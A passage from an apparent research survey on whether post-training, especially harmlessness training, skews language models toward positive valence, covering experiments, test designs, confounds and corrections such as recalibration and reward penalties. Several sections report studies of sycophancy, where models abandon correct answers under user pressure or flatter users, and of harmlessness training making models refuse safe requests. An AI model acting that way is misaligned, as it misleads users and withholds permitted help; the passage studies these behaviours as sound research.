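Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. Post-training hardly changed how the emotion representations were arranged. In the base models, the correlation between the main direction of these representations and human valence ratings was between 0.71 and 0.72, and post-training raised it by about 0.06 on average. This was well below the 0.15 threshold Hollowell had set in advance for a real difference, though a later check suggested that the increase was small but consistent.

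The arrangement of emotions is a different matter from how active each one is. A model could keep the same map of emotions while spending more time in its gloomy regions, which is roughly what happened to Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell therefore also took readings from the Gemma models on 500 neutral dialogues. If post-training generally makes models more subdued, the changes in Gemma should resemble those in Claude. They did not:

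| Gemma 2 model | Correlation with Claude's changes |
|---|---|
| 2B | –0.24 |
| 9B | +0.23 |
| 27B | +0.03 |

Individual emotions also changed differently across the models. "Spiteful" fell more than any other emotion in Claude but had the fourth-largest rise in the smallest Gemma model. "Reflective" had one of the largest rises in Claude and one of the ten largest falls in Gemma 2 27B. The changes in the 27B model also correlated only weakly with those in the two smaller Gemma models (0.23 and 0.17).

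Hollowell averaged the readings over whole dialogues that Claude had written, while the Anthropic team took them just before the model's own reply, so this is not quite a failed replication. Post-training may affect a model's internal state just before it replies as an assistant more than its representation of emotion in text it is only reading. That would explain why the base and post-trained Gemma readings were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99, compared with 0.83 for Claude on neutral prompts.

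#### Different developers, different directions

Experiments on what models write also suggest that the direction of the shift depends on the developer. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They had each model continue from the openings of replies in which Gemma had become distressed after a user repeatedly rejected its answers.

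The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When continuing from neutral openings, post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and 0% for post-trained Qwen and OLMo. Post-training therefore had no uniform effect on valence across the three models.

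In the same study, Soligo and colleagues gave Gemma extra preference training on just 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, each with a calm answer and a more frustrated one. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across the tests, which also covered factual questions and ordinary user requests. Measurements of the model's activations suggested that negative emotions had weakened internally as well. Preferences about one subject can evidently change a model's emotional tone on others, as critics of harmlessness training suppose. But these pairs rewarded calmness directly, whereas harmlessness data do so only incidentally, if at all.

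#### When valence begins to affect choices

Post-training may also change what valence does inside a model. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models describe visits to two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They added a positive or negative vector to the activations during visits to one zone, then removed it and asked the model to choose which zone to continue in. In five of the seven models, positive steering shifted the choice toward that zone and negative steering shifted it toward the other. This happened even when the descriptions were identical and only the model's stored activations from processing them differed.

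They then ran four successive versions of OLMo 2 32B on the same descriptions. The valence vector barely changed during post-training, but in the base model it had almost no effect on which zone the model chose. Its effect grew somewhat after imitation training and reached roughly its final size after preference training (DPO). The effect of the descriptions' wording developed similarly, and the model clearly favoured the zone with the more positive description only after DPO.

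A base model is not trained to answer such questions, which may partly explain its indifference. But the imitation-trained version had learned to answer questions, and its preference was still much weaker. Preference training seems to have connected an existing representation of good and bad to the model's choices. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports a related effect in which training models with DPO to prefer an arbitrary word raised the internal value they assigned to it.

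A model that favours positive options might also favour positive plot turns or verdicts, but Berg and Kaiser did not test this. They also treated OLMo's preference training as a single stage, so their results provide little evidence about harmlessness training.

#### One layer or several

Most of these comparisons rely mainly on measurements from a single layer, so they may miss changes in other layers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, gave three small post-trained models pairs of messages, one with good or bad news (such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today") and one neutral version, then copied activations from one to the other, layer by layer. Copying had its largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news, and 14% to 27% for bad news. If that is true of larger models, post-training could separately change how they process good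 and bad news.

The measure is rough, however. Venkatesh scored the models' next words against a "negative" list that included "okay", "noted" and "fine", so a reply that was unenthusiastic but not negative would have counted as negative. The study also didn't test any base models, so it can't show whether post-training created the difference in depth.

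## How to detect a skew and trace it to harmlessness training

A direct test of the popular complaint requires assistants that differ only in their harmlessness data. Ouyang and colleagues came closest with their fine-tuned copies of Mistral, but their test was very small and included no fiction or reviews. Open models and datasets now make a fuller test possible.

### Four versions of one model

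The experiment trains four versions of one base model: one on helpfulness data, one on harmlessness data, one on both, and one on neither. All four first get the same imitation training on neutral material, such as arithmetic, so that they can follow instructions. A version that lacks either kind of data gets extra neutral examples in its place, so that all four get the same amount of training.

If V is a version's average valence on some task, the main effect of harmlessness data is the average change they cause:

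main effect = ½ × [(V_harm – V_neither) + (V_both – V_help)]

The interaction is the extra change they cause in a model that also gets helpfulness data:

interaction = (V_both – V_help) – (V_harm – V_neither)

The table gives invented scores, as the percentage of stories that end happily.

| | Without harmlessness data | With harmlessness data |
|---|---|---|
| Without helpfulness data | 50 | 52 |
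| With helpfulness data | 64 | 74 |

The main effect of harmlessness data is ½ × (2 + 10) = 6 points, and the main effect of helpfulness data is ½ × (14 + 22) = 18 points. The interaction is 10 − 2 = 8 points. A researcher who compared only the first version with the last would find a 24-point gap and might wrongly attribute all of it to harmlessness training. A developer who wants to know what would happen without harmlessness data should look at the 10-point gap in the bottom row, since real assistants always get helpfulness data.

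The order of training can matter as much as the data. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one and then the other in both orders, and for both at once. The models then used simulated tools for tasks such as changing a patient's medication. On average, 84% of the gain in safety remained after later helpfulness training, but only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness remained after later safety training. A version trained on harmlessness data last might therefore behave almost like one trained only on that data, so researchers should mix the harmlessness data with the other training data. Plaut's experiment resembles the four-version design, but the models had already had safety training from their developers, and Plaut did not measure valence. *Don't Walk the Line*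 (2025) also compares training on a safety reward, a helpfulness reward and both, but scores only helpfulness and harm.

All four versions need the same training method, because the method can itself change the results. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues trained Pythia models on the same data with different methods. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the largest model's toxicity score rose from 0.51 to 0.60 after reinforcement learning but fell slightly, to 0.50, after DPO. Each version also needs several training runs, because chance alone can produce differences. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness scores varied among five models fine-tuned in similar ways.

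### Open models and datasets

The best candidates for tracing a skew are model families whose developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of training. They include OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training stages of OLMo 3. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3.

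Checkpoints can show when a change happened but not which data caused it, because a single stage usually mixes safety data with everything else. To identify the data, researchers would have to remove the safety data and repeat the training. This is feasible for OLMo 3, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) repeated the model's imitation and DPO stages, with about 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One labelled safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplied 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, or about 0.5% and 1.5%. Researchers would also have to remove other safety data, such as WildGuardMix.

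Even then, some influence of harmlessness training could remain in the other data, because other post-trained models wrote many of the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of transfer for sycophancy. In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the large Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user. The researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the preference data, yet training on these pairs raised OLMo's rate from about 12% to 35%. Training with the chosen and rejected answers swapped lowered it to 0.6%.

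A cheerful model could pass on its tone in the same way, through answers about arithmetic or code, so the same models should write the answers for all four versions. Swapping the labels would also be a good check, since a change in tone caused by the difference between the two models that wrote the answers should then reverse.

The dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem more neatly because its annotators compared the same pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Researchers could therefore train the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only versions on identical text with different labels, and the version with neither on random labels. They could also get a first result without training a model, by checking whether the preferred answers are more positive than the rejected ones under each set of labels. This would estimate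 Cov(v, r_help) and Cov(v, r_harm), the covariances that determine which kind of reward makes outputs more positive.

Separate labels are probably also more reliable. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, but on only 62% when they gave a single overall preference. However, the prompts in Ji and colleagues' dataset cover 19 categories of harm, such as drugs and cybercrime. The more helpful answer may be the one that gives better instructions for a crime, which is a poor guide to what annotators like in a story or a review.

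Large developers have trained assistants without safety data, but these models don't always suit this test. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI made a "helpful-only" GPT-4o by removing safety-related requests and refusals from its training data, then rewarding it for answering every request. If this model wrote darker stories than the ordinary GPT-4o, either the missing safety data or the added compliance training could be the cause.

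Results from open models may also not apply to leading models. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested whether ending a question with "right?" makes models more likely to agree. Recent leading models resisted this nudge, but none of the four open families did at any stage of training, perhaps because their developers leave out some step.

### Items that swap who benefits

Forecasting questions can isolate valence as Yongsatianchot and Marsella's test of wishful thinking does, by changing only who benefits from an event. Suppose a regulator must decide whether two bus companies may merge. It objected at first, but the companies have since offered to sell some of their routes. In one version, a driver named Nora will be promoted if the regulator approves the merger. In the other, she will lose her job if it does. Nora has no influence on the decision, so the right probability is the same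 in both versions, even though nobody knows what it is.

As before, let t be the true chance of approval, y a lean towards "yes" and g a lean towards good news. The model's estimate of the chance of approval is t + y + g if Nora benefits and t + y − g if she loses. Half the difference between the two estimates is g, since t and y cancel. The table shows two invented models, with t set at 50.

| | Consistent optimist | Overclaimer |
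|---|---|---|
| Approval, Nora benefits | 65 | 60 |
| Rejection, Nora benefits | 35 | 60 |
| Approval, Nora loses | 35 | 60 |
| Rejection, Nora loses | 65 | 60 |
| OptimismBench score | 0 | +20 |
| Lean towards good news (g) | 15 | 0 |

The optimist's answers always add up to 100, so OptimismBench gives it a perfect score, but the swap reveals its bias. OptimismBench wrongly classifies the overclaimer as an optimist, even though it doesn't lean towards good news.

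The stake in such items must not give evidence about the event. A question about rain would fail if one version concerned a farmer whose crops are dying, because dying crops suggest a dry spell. Items should also not state a probability, since models tend to repeat it. The person who benefits should usually be a third party, because sycophancy could also raise the estimate if the user stands to gain. Comparing items about Nora with items about the user would help separate sycophancy from positivity bias.

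Researchers use a similar swap to test moral judgments. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 1,591 pairs of posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each pair describes one dispute from both sides. A model that clears both narrators of blame favors whoever tells the story.

Swaps don't work for stories, which have no correct ending. There, the evidence has to come from comparing the four versions with one another.

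### Testing for a common shift

To find out whether a shift is global, researchers would have the same versions produce stories, reviews, summaries, forecasts and risk ratings. They would score the outputs so that higher means more positive, which for risk ratings means a lower estimate of danger. To put the tasks on one scale, they would divide each task's shift by the standard deviation of the helpfulness-only version's scores on that task.

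The table shows two possible outcomes, using invented numbers. Each number is the shift from the helpfulness-only version to the version with both kinds of data.

| | Stories | Reviews | Summaries | Forecasts | Risk ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global shift** | | | | | | |
| Family A | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.38 |
| Family B | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.20 |
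| Family C | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.58 |
| **Task-by-task shifts** | | | | | | |
| Family A | +0.6 | +0.5 | –0.1 | +0.1 | –0.4 | +0.14 |
| Family B | +0.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 | –0.2 | –0.2 | +0.10 |
| Family C | +0.9 | +0.2 | –0.3 | +0.2 | –0.5 | +0.10 |

In a global shift, all tasks shift in the same direction, and a model family with a large shift on one task has large shifts on the others. In a task-by-task shift, harmlessness data make stories happier but risk ratings more alarmed, and a family's shift in reviews is a poor predictor of its shift in forecasts. The average shift is positive in both cases, so a single overall score would hide the difference.

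Sycophancy is a real example of the task-by-task pattern. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B at each stage of training. Imitation training made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but more likely to share a user's opinions and to flatter users who asked for advice. In OLMo 3, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 78% to 61%, while the rate of sharing opinions rose from 72% to 80% and the rate of flattery rose from 53% to 84%.

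The choice of test can also change which training stage seems responsible. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because models were about as sycophantic before it as after it. But Blank and colleagues found that preference training more than doubled sycophantic agreement in the same model, OLMo 3 7B. Both teams had users challenge correct answers, but they used different questions and forms of pressure. A claim that harmlessness training makes models "more positive" would be just as unreliable if it rested on one test.

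Shifts in the same direction are weak evidence when only one model family is tested. If five unrelated shifts were equally likely to go up or down, all five would go up once in 32 tries. Testing more families helps, but shifts that grow together across families may only reflect how strongly each developer trained its model. Researchers could check this by measuring something unrelated to valence, such as the number of bulleted lists. If lists increase along with happy endings, strength of training is the more likely explanation.

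A shift across several tasks can also come from something more specific than valence, such as a belief instilled in training. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on reactions that implied particular beliefs, then tried to predict how their other choices would change. Valence alone explained about 30% of the variation in a held-out model, and the trained belief had about twice as much weight as valence.

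Even within one task, the same training data can have opposite effects on different kinds of text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) added 2,000 labelled examples of human and AI-written news to otherwise identical training data. The model became better at telling the two apart in newspaper and textbook passages, but in chat messages it tended to mistake each for the other. A test of the global claim therefore needs several kinds of story and several kinds of forecast.

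### Confounds

Refusals can shift the average valence of a model's stories even if the stories it does write are unchanged. Suppose a version trained only on helpfulness data writes 50 dark stories with a valence of –0.4 and 50 light ones with a valence of +0.4, for an average of zero. If a version trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data writes the same stories except for 30 dark ones, which it refuses to write, the remaining 70 average +0.17.

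Keeping the refusals in the average creates the opposite problem, because a classifier may score an apology as negative, which could hide any real effect. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on helpfulness data alone, it refused 0.1% of safe requests and used the word "sorry" in 0.1% of its outputs. Adding harmlessness data raised these rates to 34% and 20%. The best solution is to compare valence only on requests that every version answered and to report refusals separately. Forecasts need similar care, since an answer of 50% may be noncommittal. Cho and Koshiyama excluded such answers, which made up between 2% and 30% of the total, depending on the model.

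Harmlessness training can still affect a model's answers when the refusal rate is low. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models often complied with a risky request but gave a safe answer. A softened story would be one such answer.

Length is another problem, because the helpful part of Anthropic's data contains longer conversations than the harmless part. A version trained on the helpful part may therefore write longer stories, which have more room for a happy aftermath. Researchers can ask every version for the same number of words and check that each complies.

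Sampling temperature should be the same for all versions, but that isn't enough, because a model with a strong favourite ending will vary little at any ordinary temperature. One way around this is to avoid sampling. Researchers could take stories with two human-written endings, one happy and one sad, and compare the probabilities that each version gives them. If training reaches its optimum, the formula for reward training implies

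change in log(P(happy) / P(sad)) = (r(happy) – r(sad)) / β

so the measurement would also show how much more the reward favoured the happy ending. It would remove differences in length and refusals as well, since every version would be scoring the same text.

When versions write their own text, sentiment classifiers may mistake a dark subject for a negative attitude. That error is especially harmful here because harmlessness training may well reduce the number of dark words. Before using a classifier, researchers should test it on favourable and unfavourable reviews of both grim and cheerful books. For example, it should give a high score to "a harrowing account of a massacre, and the best novel I have read this year".

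Using a language model as the judge avoids some of these errors, but the judge may share the bias. Adding the same amount to every story's score preserves the differences between versions unless scores reach the top of the scale. If the judge adds three points on a scale that stops at 10, stories that deserve 5 and 9 get 8 and 10, which halves the difference. Plaut reduced the risk that models would learn one judge's quirks by using two judges, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-32B, and having each evaluate the models trained on the other's scores. This wouldn't remove a bias that both judges share, so people should also rate a sample of the outputs without knowing which version wrote them.

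## How a skew could be corrected

The easiest way to correct a skew is to change the prompt, which any user can do. More involved methods adjust the model's answers after it produces them, or change the data and rewards used to train it.

### Warnings and strict instructions

Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they describe as removing about a third of its optimism.

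The drop may not mean less optimism. A model that followed the warning would lower its estimates for good outcomes and raise those for bad ones. If both changed by the same amount, the mean over all the questions would stay at 49.5. A lower mean over both kinds of question therefore indicates less overclaiming. If the mean covers only good outcomes, the model may have become less optimistic, but it may also have lowered its estimates for bad outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama don't say which questions they averaged, and 49.5 matches neither of the averages they publish for GPT-5.4 elsewhere.

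Stricter instructions can have a much larger effect. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, had 12 models judge 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The models had to decide whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. With a standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the proposals that reviewers had considered unsound. A stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table gives percentages for the standard prompt, then the strict one.

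| Model | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 26.0 → 80.1 | 91.8 → 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 → 100 | 74.6 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 → 72.2 | 97.2 → 66.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7 → 76.4 | 98.1 → 60.4 |

On average, the strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at judging. The mean of the two success rates was about 59% under the standard prompt and 58% under the strict one, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 was the best judge under the standard prompt but rejected every proposal under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did improve. Since the same instruction can improve one model's judgment and make another's much worse, a developer would have to test it on good work as well as bad.

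The reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, while the models saw only the plans. But the models also approved about 65% of the unsound proposals in a smaller set that experts had judged from the plans alone.

### Sampling and story plans

Raising the sampling temperature does little to make book reviews less positive. By the earlier estimate, each of Llama-2-chat's reviews had about a 98% chance of being positive at a temperature of 1.2. Even if temperature acted directly on the verdict, raising it to 1.5 would lower that chance only to about 96%. In practice it acts on every word, so the text becomes incoherent first. When Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 without restricting the choice of words, only 51% of the model's reviews were coherent by their measure. They also tried starting at a temperature of 10 and lowering it to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, but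 this didn't restore the missing variety. Asking for reviews in the voice of a celebrity worked better for Llama-2-chat, though most books still received only praise.

Planning a story's turning points can make it more suspenseful. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* tested three ways of having a model write a story from an outline. In the first, the model wrote a plain outline. In the second, the outline had to mark the point of no return, the major setback and the climax. In the third, people supplied the setback and climax. Annotators who didn't know which version was which ranked the second most suspenseful 48% of the time and the first 8% of the time. The setbacks and climaxes that people wrote did not add further suspense, and sometimes made the plot illogical.

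The researchers also specified an arc for each story, such as a steady decline, and compared sets of these stories with sets written from plain outlines. Annotators found the sets with specified arcs more diverse in 68% of comparisons and less diverse in 23%. The paper summarizes these results as improvements of over 40%, but that figure is a difference in win rates, measured in percentage points. The diversity percentages are also consistent with a total of only 22 comparisons.

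Neither test measured how positive the stories were, but specifying the arc gives a user direct control over the ending. In one of these stories, a man follows a ghostly woman through a burning manor, believing she is leading him to safety, and dies. An annotator liked the twist because the other stories were so straightforward and positive.

A developer could use this method to imitate the human mix of endings by choosing an arc at random before each story. But GPT-4 wrote a steady decline only a third of the time when asked, so requesting one for 15% of stories, the human share, would produce declines in only about 5%. The developer would have to request declines more often, or check each story and regenerate it if it didn't follow the chosen arc.

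More elaborate plans also increase suspense. Sui and colleagues had a model extract seven key scenes from an admired short story, adapt them to a new idea and then write the story. The plan stated what each scene should reveal or withhold. This method raised the share of wrong guesses about the ending from 14% to 34% in the last fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories, compared with 61% for stories from *The New Yorker*. Scores on a standard writing benchmark did not change significantly. The method adds two steps per story and makes endings harder to predict, but not necessarily sadder.

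### Recalibrating forecasts

Forecasts can be corrected without changing the model, as long as there are enough past questions with known answers. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts a probability p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 – p)), and adjusts it:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Researchers choose a and b to fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. A value of a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, a value below 1 pulls them towards it, and b moves them all up or down.

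This formula can't separate a lean towards "yes" from a lean towards good news. In the earlier example, a model's forecasts are 15 points too high when "yes" is good news and 5 points too high when it is bad news. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the best single shift would lower every forecast by about 10 points, leaving the good-news forecasts 5 points too high and the bad-news forecasts 5 points too low.

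The remedy is to add another term, d × w, where w is +1 if "yes" would be good news, −1 if it would be bad news and 0 if it would be neither. The fitted b then corrects the lean towards "yes", and the fitted d corrects the lean towards good news. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a similar term to give each of nine sources of questions its own correction. Its model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket but underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic data. Nobody appears to have fitted a term for good or bad news.

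#### Why making the answers add up isn't enough

Forcing the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100% removes overclaiming but not optimism. It requires no data on past outcomes. Suppose the true chance of success is 50%, and a model leans 10 points towards "yes" and 15 points towards good news. It gives success 75% and failure 45%, for a total of 120%. Taking 10 points off each gives 65% and 35%, which are consistent, but the estimate for success is still 15 points too high.

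#### What recalibration achieves

Fitted corrections can greatly improve forecasts. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models that had no special training for the task by 0.077 to 0.102. That is a large gain, given that answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The correction made the models' probabilities more accurate but hardly changed how they ranked outcomes by likelihood. It also required known outcomes from the same field, which forecasters often lack.

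A borrowed correction can make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested a fixed a of √3, about 1.73, with no b, on the assumption that models hedge too much. This worsened Brier scores by 1.7% and the squared error between forecasts for an event and its opposite by 61%. For example, if a model gives both an event and its opposite 60%, the correction raises each to about 67% and the total from 120% to 134%.

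Well-calibrated forecasts can also be nearly useless. If 35% of events happen, a forecaster who always answers 35% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify which events are more likely. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a similar result for models labelling social science data. Platt scaling often cut calibration error from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but it did so by squeezing the models' confidence into a narrow range, and their predictions became no more useful.

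### Adding preference pairs

Stories and reviews have no outcomes to fit a correction to, so a lasting correction has to come from training. One approach is to change the comparisons a reward model learns from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does this for five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The researchers looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. For jargon, GPT-4o added technical terms to the rejected answer, and the preferred answer was left unchanged. The researchers then trained existing reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones.

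After the correction, the reward models disagreed with the majority choice of three people in 32.5% of cases on average, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often models and people preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

Disagreement fell on average, including by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but for sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already preferred sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap. This failure matters for positivity bias because sycophancy is the closest of the five features to cheerfulness. The paper's example of a sycophantic answer praises a question about exercise as insightful and calls the benefits "truly amazing".

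Anyone who adapts the method to emotional tone should first check that the reward model scores cheerful answers higher than people do. They could then build new pairs by, for example, adding a sudden reconciliation to a rejected story about two estranged brothers. But if the cheerful answer always loses, the reward model may learn to penalize cheerfulness even in a wedding toast, so the data would also need pairs in which a needlessly gloomy answer loses.

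Another weakness is that the altered answer was already the worse one, so a reward model can often choose correctly without relying on the added feature. Pairs that differ only in their ending would train it on that feature more directly. The researchers also tested only the reward models, so the effect on an assistant trained with them is unknown.

### Changing the reward

A developer can also leave the preference data unchanged and subtract the unwanted part of the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out how to do this for sycophancy.

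#### When training increases sycophancy

Their analysis concerns requests in which the user holds a false belief, which an answer can either agree with or correct. Reward training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its correcting answers. Training to the optimum therefore makes agreement more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When training is light, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough.

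The size of the change also depends on how undecided the starting model is. If the model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions, then scored them with the reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the output more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

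Their remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, where

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. They prove that the penalty keeps agreement from rising above its level before training. Of all the models that meet this condition, the result is also the closest, in KL terms, to the one that ordinary training would produce. The penalty therefore changes as little as possible of what training is meant to teach.

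Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and picking the highest-scoring answers. Annotators who write a prompt and then judge the answers may favour answers that share their own mistaken beliefs, so Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that rewards would be less sycophantic if different people wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

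#### A penalty on valence

The same idea can be adapted to positivity bias by replacing agreement with valence:

r′ = r – λv, with λ = Cov(v, r)/Var(v)

Here λ is the slope of a straight line that predicts an answer's reward from its valence. Subtracting λv removes that trend, because

Cov(v, r′) = Cov(v, r) – λ Var(v) = 0

In the earlier two-ending example, where a happy ending scores 0.1 higher than a sad one, the covariance is 0.025 and the variance of v is 0.25, so λ is 0.1. This cancels the happy ending's advantage, so training on r′ leaves the two endings equally likely instead of producing 73% happy endings.

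The penalty doesn't depend on where the skew came from, so a developer could use it without knowing whether helpfulness or harmlessness data caused the skew. But the developer has to calculate λ separately for each kind of request. If the reward is 0.1 higher for happy endings in stories and 0.1 higher for gloomy answers about medicines, the two skews can cancel in a pooled calculation, which would make the penalty zero and leave both uncorrected.

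Removing the covariance is also guaranteed to work only when training is light. Suppose one happy ending in ten is brilliant and scores 2, the other happy endings score 0, and every sad ending scores 0.5. Happy endings score lower on average (0.2), so the covariance is negative and λ is –0.3, a bonus for happiness. But with β at 0.5, training multiplies the few brilliant endings so strongly that happy endings rise from 50% to 70% without the bonus, and to 81% with it. Shapira and colleagues' formula, applied to happy endings, instead gives a penalty of about 0.43, which restores their share to 50%.

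A valence penalty has drawbacks even when λ is set correctly. If thorough answers tend to be warm, the penalty offsets this by favouring the colder of two equally thorough answers. Experiments on Claude's emotion vectors suggest that reducing warmth can make replies harsher. The penalty could also raise the scores of slurs and threats, because they are very negative, so developers should apply it only to harmless requests. A model trained against a sentiment classifier may also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, for example by adding grim words to a happy story.

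#### A looser KL penalty for emotional words

Krasitskii and colleagues tried to restore emotion in summaries by changing the KL penalty instead of the reward. They weakened the penalty by 30% or 50% for words that carry sentiment and left it unchanged for all others.

| Training | Sentiment variance | Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.210 | 35.8 |
| Standard RLHF | 0.121 | 36.8 |
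| Penalty weakened by 30% | 0.158 | 36.5 |
| Penalty weakened by 50% | 0.167 | 36.3 |

Human ratings of expressiveness rose from 2.1 to 2.9, compared with 3.4 for the imitation-only summaries. The researchers report that the change reduced the loss of sentiment by 18.2% and 21.7%. It is unclear how they calculated these figures, because the variances in the table imply that the summaries regained 42% and 52% of what RLHF had removed.

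It is also unclear why the method works, since a weaker penalty should make summaries even flatter if the reward favours neutral wording.

Even if this method reliably reduces flattening, it could make a positivity bias worse. If the reward is higher for happy words than for sad ones, training would have more room to replace sad words with happy ones. The results don't include an average sentiment score, so they can't show whether this happened.

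### Choosing the right valence for each request

The main objection to all these corrections is that people often want an assistant to be positive. A nervous beginner may give up after a harsh review, and people generally want a birthday poem to be cheerful. These are good reasons not to make every output neutral. A correction can instead aim for the valence that suits each request.

A summary should be as positive or negative as its source. Expert judgments of the same work can show how positive a review should be. A forecast should match how often such events happen, whether or not the news is welcome. An assistant can still choose words that comfort a frightened patient without lowering its estimate of the danger.

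A skew is harder to correct in fiction because there is no correct ending. A user's request should come first, so a writer who asks for a cynical story should get one. Without such a request, a developer could aim for the mix of endings in human stories of the same kind, though magazine fiction and amateur fiction would give different targets. The base model is a poor target for fiction, since OLMo's base model wrote far more conflict than human authors did.

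The valence penalty can meet any of these targets, because a smaller λ preserves some of the preference for happy endings. In the two-ending example, if 60% of comparable human stories end happily, a λ of about 0.06 will match that rate. For a birthday poem, λ can be zero. During training, a developer could raise λ when the average valence drifts above the target and lower it when the average falls below.

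The target should apply to the average of many stories, not to each one. If human stories are slightly positive on average, penalizing every story for its distance from that average would correct the positivity bias but make the stories flat, because a hundred mildly pleasant stories would score better than a mixture of comedies and tragedies.
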